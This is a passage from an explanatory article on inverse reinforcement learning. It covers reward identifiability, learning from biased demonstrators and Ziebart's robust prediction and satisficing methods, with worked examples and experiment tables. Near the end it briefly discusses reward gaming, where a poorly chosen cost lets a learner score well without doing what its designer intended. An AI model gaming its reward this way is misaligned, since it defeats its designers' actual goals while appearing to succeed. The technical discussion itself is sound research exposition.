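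For example, on the icy road, rewards of +500 for ice and −500 for a clear road cancel exactly if the chance of ice is 50 per cent, so a learner that assumes this chance cannot distinguish them from zero rewards. If the true chance is 51 per cent, the road's expected reward is 10, and larger rewards would leave a larger remainder. A wrong discount factor causes the same problem with potential shaping, because the bonus and the penalty no longer cancel.

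This worst case requires rewards with huge terms that happen to offset each other. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. Ziebart's taxi model, with its 22 road features, could not give one street +500 for ice. A neural network might, so the extensions that made the method more flexible also increased the risk of this error.

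They also proved that, under any continuous model of behaviour, a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Someone who takes the crisps 51 per cent of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who takes them 49 per cent of the time, but the two have opposite preferences. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the measure of distance ignores the size of rewards. Confusing these two people counts as a total failure under that measure, although a person this close to indifferent would barely mind getting the wrong snack.

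A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing the cheaper, larger bag beside it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both bags, it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Asking a person to compare two options has an advantage here, since both are in front of them.

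### Experiments with irrational people

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much such errors matter in practice. They used simulated people, because nobody can assign a bias to a real person or look up their true reward. They took the equation that defines optimal planning and altered one part at a time. Changing the discounting made a planner short-sighted, changing the transition probabilities made it optimistic or gave it an illusion of control, and changing the rewards made it averse to losses. The learner computed the exact probability of each candidate reward from the simulated behaviour, first in 20 random MDPs with ten states and 64 candidate rewards, and then in a small grid world. In a driving simulator, where exact calculation was not possible, it used an approximation.

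When the learner knew the bias, irrationality often helped it infer the reward. In the random MDPs, every type of bias except the one modelled on loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. In the driving task, for example, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so the learner gained about half of the information it needed to identify the reward. Similarly, in the snack example, a perfectly consistent person would take the crisps every day, so the learner could tell that they prefer crisps, but not by how much.

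The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed that a biased planner was Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength usually still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did one that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. However, people have many biases at once, and the learner in this study chose from only a short list of possible rewards.

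### Can a learner separate values from biases?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that a learner cannot infer both a person's bias and their reward from behaviour alone. The person who usually picks crisps may prefer crisps and mostly act on that preference, prefer fruit and systematically do the opposite of what they want, or want neither and follow a habit. Each explanation pairs a reward with a way of turning rewards into actions, and all three fit every observation equally well.

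Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not single out the sensible one. An explanation in which the person minimises the opposite of their real reward is barely longer than one in which they maximise the real reward, and an explanation based on habit needs no reward at all.

Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan replied in 2019 that a learner can make progress if it may assume a little more. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across many tasks. In one version, the learner already knows the rewards for some tasks, infers from those how the person plans, and applies this to the rest. In another, it starts by assuming that the person is close to optimal and then learns the deviations. The gains were small, which Chan and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues attributed to the brittleness of their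 neural networks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the practical difficulties as significant.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a different assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would explain why someone repeats yesterday's choice, which saves effort, but not why someone would reliably defeat their own aims, so the perverse explanation becomes unlikely. The assumption seems reasonable, but the learner must have it before seeing the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore still holds when the learner has only behaviour to learn from, and the replies show what a designer could add. Ziebart's later work instead tries to outperform imperfect demonstrators without modelling their mistakes.

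### Are preferences the right target?

Even perfect inference would recover only preferences, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue are the wrong target for AI alignment. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a learner that knows only what someone prefers cannot tell how they would judge something new. Assigning a single number to each outcome also implies that people can always trade one value against another. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may have no exchange rate between freedom and security. Ordinary reward functions also have trouble with commitments over time, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of the present state includes the promise. Preferences also change, sometimes because people reflect on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its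 role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards.

There are still good reasons to use preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can work well in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Choosing a route to work is one such setting. They also grant that reward functions are compact, while a list of separate judgements offers little guidance about an option that is not on it. Agreed standards have problems too, because someone has to decide what they are, and a system may then override what people who disagreed want for themselves. An assistant that ignored its user's preferences would be a poor one, so even a system built around its role would need some way to infer them.

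## How did Ziebart's later work deal with unfamiliar data and imperfect demonstrators?

Maximum causal entropy has a worst-case guarantee on log-loss. After Ziebart moved to Chicago, he and his students extended this worst-case reasoning to other measures of error and to inputs unlike the training data. He calls the approach adversarial prediction.

### Prediction as a game

Adversarial prediction treats learning as a game. The predictor chooses a probability for each possible answer. The adversary then chooses probabilities for the true answers, and tries to make the predictor's expected loss as large as possible. But the adversary's answers must reproduce certain statistics of the training data, such as how often cyclists appear in pictures of wet roads. The predictor therefore solves

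min over P̂, max over P̌ in Ξ, of the expected loss(P̂, P̌),

where P̂ is the predictor's distribution, P̌ is the adversary's, and Ξ is the set of distributions that match the statistics.

If the loss is log-loss, the solution is the distribution in Ξ with the highest conditional entropy, a result Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid published in 2004. Maximum entropy is therefore one case of the game. Matching the statistics corresponds to feature matching, and the multipliers on the statistics again become the weights θ.

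Log-loss doesn't account for some mistakes being worse than others. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (2018) gives a prediction rule that works with any table of losses. The adversary's payoff for an answer is the predictor's expected loss if that answer were true, plus a score for how well the training statistics support it. The predictor chooses the probabilities that minimize the largest payoff.

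Suppose a car has to decide whether a shape ahead is a pedestrian. Missing a pedestrian carries a loss of 10, braking for nothing carries a loss of 1, and the statistics support both answers equally. If the car brakes with probability *p*, its expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) when there is a pedestrian and *p* when there is not. The worst-case expected loss is smallest when these are equal, at *p* = 10/11, so a car that minimises it brakes about 91 per cent of the time. A maximum-entropy predictor would give a 50 per cent chance of a pedestrian whatever the losses, and leave the decision to a separate step.

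*Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures* (2017) applies the game to answers with several linked parts, such as which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Ziebart also worked on active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people label next, first with Anqi Liu and Lev Reyzin and later with Sima Behpour. In fair classification, Ashkan Rezaei, Ziebart and others added requirements such as equal approval rates for two groups.

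### Inputs that were rare in training

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs met in use differ from those seen in training, but the relation between input and answer stays the same. The usual remedy weights each training example by how much more common its input is in use than in training. Suppose a car's vision system is trained on 990 pictures taken by day and 10 taken at night, but the car will do half its driving at night. Each night picture then counts about 100 times as much as a day picture, and the ten night pictures carry half of the total weight, so a different ten could produce a very different system. Liu and Ziebart (2014) object in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* that this approach often makes confident predictions from very little evidence.

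In their version of the game, the predictor's loss depends on the inputs met in use, but the adversary has to match statistics only on the training inputs. For log-loss, the solution is

P(y | x) = exp((P_train(x) / P_use(x)) θ·f(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without the ratio, this is logistic regression, a standard classifier. Suppose the weights give one of two answers log-odds of 3, which is a confidence of 95 per cent. If the input is ten times rarer in training than in use, the ratio is 0.1, the log-odds shrink to 0.3 and the confidence falls to 57 per cent. For an input that never occurs in training, it falls to 50 per cent. The adversary can change the answers for such inputs with little or no effect on the training statistics, so the statistics are poor evidence about them.

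The ratio can also raise confidence. For an input ten times more common in training than in use, log-odds of 3 become 30, which is near certainty. Mistakes on such an input do little harm as long as it really is rare in use. But if the designer has misjudged where people will use the system, it will be extremely confident about inputs that come up all the time.

Liu and Ziebart tested the method on four public datasets, where the task was to tell whether a mushroom was poisonous, a car acceptable, a game of noughts and crosses won, or a nursery-school applicant recommended. They drew 50 biased training samples from each dataset and tested on unbiased ones. They measured log-loss in base 2, so a predictor that always answers "fifty-fifty" scores 1, and lower is better. Their reply in the public reviews of *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* gives these averages:

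| Dataset | Robust | Reweighted | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.95 | 2.98 | 3.90 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Car | 0.78 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Nursery | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A loss of 3.90 means that logistic regression typically gave the right answer a probability of about 7 per cent, much worse than a uniform guess. The robust method typically gave it 52 per cent. One reviewer objected that the robust method was barely better than a uniform guess in most cases. Liu and Ziebart replied that even a small, statistically significant gain over a uniform guess was hard to achieve on these tasks, and that real systems need predictors that output "I don't know" when appropriate.

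In the nursery data, the patterns in the biased samples mostly held for everyone, and the two methods that relied on them did better than the cautious one. A learner without labelled examples from the new setting can't tell in advance whether such patterns will hold.

The method also needs the ratio P_train(x)/P_use(x) for every input. Liu and Ziebart treated estimating this ratio as a separate problem, and in their experiments they limited how extreme it could be. Their datasets have at most 22 columns, and estimating how common a particular photograph or conversation is would be far harder. The designer needs unlabelled examples from the setting of use, so the formula offers little protection in a situation nobody foresaw. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) extends the method to other losses and lets the designer assume that some features generalise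 more widely than others, which makes the predictions more confident if the assumption is right.

A value learner could use such a formula to become less sure of what people want as situations become less familiar. But the formula assumes that people judge a given situation the same way in both settings, and it does not correct a wrong model of how they choose.

### What Ziebart has said about AI safety

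In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Ziebart lists his grant as "Towards Safer Inductive Learning". According to the project summary in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, people can safely answer "I don't know" to many questions, while AI systems tend to be most confident in situations unlike their past experience, where people would be least sure. Ziebart proposed worst-case prediction as the remedy, with a different penalty for each kind of mistake.

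He made the same argument when Davey (2018) interviewed him for *How AI Handles Uncertainty*. A detector trained on daytime pictures may fail at night and still, in Ziebart's words, "make strong predictions that are just inaccurate". He would like an uncertain system to ask for more information. A self-driving car has no time to ask, but Davey suggests it could slow down and watch what other cars do.

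The interview also describes an experiment in object detection, where a system draws a box around each object in a picture. Ten people asked to box a half-hidden person would probably draw ten different boxes, so Ziebart's training procedure adds this kind of disagreement to the data. On a task from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, he, Behpour and Kris Kitani achieved over 16 per cent better performance than the best method that trains on artificially altered pictures. Ziebart thought the approach could scale up to autonomous cars, but he had then tried it only in training settings.

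Ziebart gives no view on catastrophic risk from AI or on regulation in the grant summary, the interview or his faculty profile. Accepting a grant from an organisation that worries about such risks does not show that he shares its views.

### Beating the demonstrator on every cost

The maximum-entropy model allows for mistakes, but it treats bad ones as exponentially rare. If one demonstration has costs of 4 and 4 on two features, and a much worse one has costs of 20 and 20, feature matching aims for the average, 12 and 12, even though the first demonstration shows that the person can do far better. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues raised this problem with Ziebart's 2008 method in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (2022). Outliers that do not fit the method's model of noise can shift the learned weights and so change which path the learner rates as best.

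Their alternative is subdominance, which measures how far behaviour falls short of beating a demonstration on every cost feature by a margin. For a learner's path ξ and a demonstration ξ̃, it is

subdom(ξ, ξ̃) = Σₖ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)) + 1),

where fₖ is the path's total on cost feature *k*. The slope αₖ sets the margin, because the learner must beat the demonstration by 1/αₖ to score zero on that feature. Take slopes of 1, a learner with costs (2, 5) and a demonstration with costs (4, 4). The first feature contributes max(0, 2 − 4 + 1) = 0 and the second contributes 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, so the subdominance is 2.

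If the learner lowers its second cost to 3, its subdominance is zero. Its total cost is then lower than the demonstrator's under any positive weights, so the learner doesn't need to know the demonstrator's weights, which can even change from one demonstration to the next. The hopeless demonstration adds nothing to the sum, so it doesn't influence learning. However, the designer has to choose features for which less is always better. Miles of motorway would not qualify, since some drivers enjoy them.

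Often no path can beat every demonstration, for example when one driver is the fastest and another uses the least fuel. Ziebart and colleagues therefore call a policy 78 per cent superhuman if it beats 78 per cent of the demonstrations on every cost feature. Their 2022 method searches for cost weights whose best path has the lowest subdominance. Like IRL, it infers weights, but it selects them by how well the resulting path performs rather than by how well they explain the person's behaviour.

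They tested the method on people moving a computer cursor to a target. The costs were squares of quantities such as position and speed, so a few wild movements could dominate an average. The new method was 78 per cent superhuman, compared with 50 per cent for the standard objective. Removing bad demonstrations first raised the standard objective's score to 72 per cent, so careful data cleaning would achieve most of the gain, though the new method does this work automatically.

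Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, applied subdominance to decisions about people. Common definitions of fairness conflict, so a designer usually has to decide how much of one to give up for another, or for accuracy. Memarrast and colleagues instead trained a classifier to outdo existing decisions on accuracy and three fairness measures together. They used two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, but the decisions the classifier had to beat were simulated, with errors added. Its advantage grew quickly as they added more errors, partly because those decisions got worse. The approach assumes the original decisions roughly reflect the right trade-offs.

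### Acceptable rather than optimal

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Rushit Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025), which Ziebart co-wrote, drops the assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal. It starts from the economist Herbert Simon's theory that people facing hard decisions satisfice, meaning they settle for behaviour that meets their standards. For example, a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be content with a slow, jerky landing.

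This changes what a learner has to achieve, because matching or even beating average performance does not make its behaviour acceptable on each occasion. Suppose a commuter takes 18 minutes on ordinary mornings and 12 on mornings with an early meeting, and has equal numbers of each. A learner that always takes 15 minutes matches the average but is late for every meeting. A learner that always takes 11 minutes is acceptable every morning, even without knowing about the meetings.

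Shah and colleagues use subdominance as the penalty in reinforcement learning. The learner tries the task, compares its costs with those of the demonstrations, and adjusts its policy to reduce the shortfall, without ever inferring a reward function. They also prove a lower bound on how often the result will be acceptable. If the learner beats 80 of 100 demonstrations by the full margin on every feature, it should be acceptable for at least 80 per cent of new ones on average. The bound requires, among other things, that the new demonstrations come from the same source and that the features capture the demonstrator's standards. An earlier version, *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* (2024), appeared at a workshop on aligning AI with people whose values differ.

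In the experiments, demonstrations for five simulated control tasks came from a mediocre computer policy, and a sixth set came from inexperienced people playing the lunar-lander game with an Xbox controller. The researchers knew the true reward but hid it from the learners. The table gives average true returns, where higher is better. The satisficing column shows the version that learns by trial and error and compares whole attempts. The rival methods include adversarial IRL.

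| Task | Demonstrations | Best rival | Satisficing | Satisficing, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 116 | 200 | 198 | 200 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 256 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopper | 858 | 2,657 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,595 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walker | 891 | 526 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | −75 | 193 | −487 |

With human players as demonstrators, satisficing had an average return of 193, compared with the players' 173, while all five rival methods had negative returns. This is the most relevant result for learning from people, but it depended on the version of satisficing used. Shah and colleagues tried five versions on these data, and the other four scored between −487 and 6. They also fixed the lander's starting push and the terrain, so the result does not show that the learner could land under other conditions.

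On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a rival method that infers a reward from ranked demonstrations earned 2,657, against 1,470 for satisficing. Both methods used the same cost features, but the rival also needed the rankings. It did badly on the walker and the human lander data, where satisficing beat the demonstrations. When Shah and colleagues removed the best demonstrations, satisficing generally held up better than a similar rival method, except on the half-cheetah.

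### Do the cost features capture what people care about?

Suppose a learner judges routes only by travel time and fuel use, and a driver takes a slightly longer route to avoid a school at drop-off time. A learner that saves a minute and some fuel by driving past the school gates does better than the driver on both features, so its route is acceptable under the theory. A learner that copied the driver would have avoided the school, even though its features don't include the reason for the detour. So when a feature is missing, trying to outperform people is riskier than imitating them.

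The experiments contain a version of this problem, in which some policies were often acceptable by the paper's measure but worse than the demonstrations at the task. Shah and colleagues compared how often each learner and a randomly chosen demonstration beat the demonstrations on every cost feature. On the hopper, the top method, which trains the learner to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator, succeeded 6.4 times as often as a random demonstration, but its true return was 601, compared with 858 for the demonstrations. On the walker, simply copying actions succeeded 8.7 times as often as a random demonstration and also earned less than the demonstrations.

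Shah and colleagues describe how a badly chosen cost can mislead their learner. Suppose every step costs 10 until the task succeeds. A demonstration that succeeds after four steps costs 40, one that succeeds after six costs 60, and one that ends in failure after three costs 30. This cost therefore favors failing quickly over succeeding. Shah and colleagues compare the problem with reward gaming, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designer intended.

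Shah and colleagues address the difficulty of choosing features by learning them. A person labels demonstrations as acceptable or not, and a neural network finds three cost features on which the acceptable ones tend to dominate the others. The network learns from pairs of demonstrations, using the Bradley–Terry formula with subdominance in place of reward. This produced the best result of any method on the walker, and Shah and colleagues take the results as some evidence that a learner need not know the demonstrator's own cost features.

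The lunar lander is a counterexample. With computer-generated demonstrations, the learned-features version beat the demonstrations on the hand-chosen costs more often than any other method did, but its average return was −269, while theirs was 113. When human players gave the demonstrations, its average return was −487. Learning the features also brings back part of the problem that satisficing was meant to avoid, because the learner again has to infer what matters to people from their judgements, using an assumed model of how people make comparisons.
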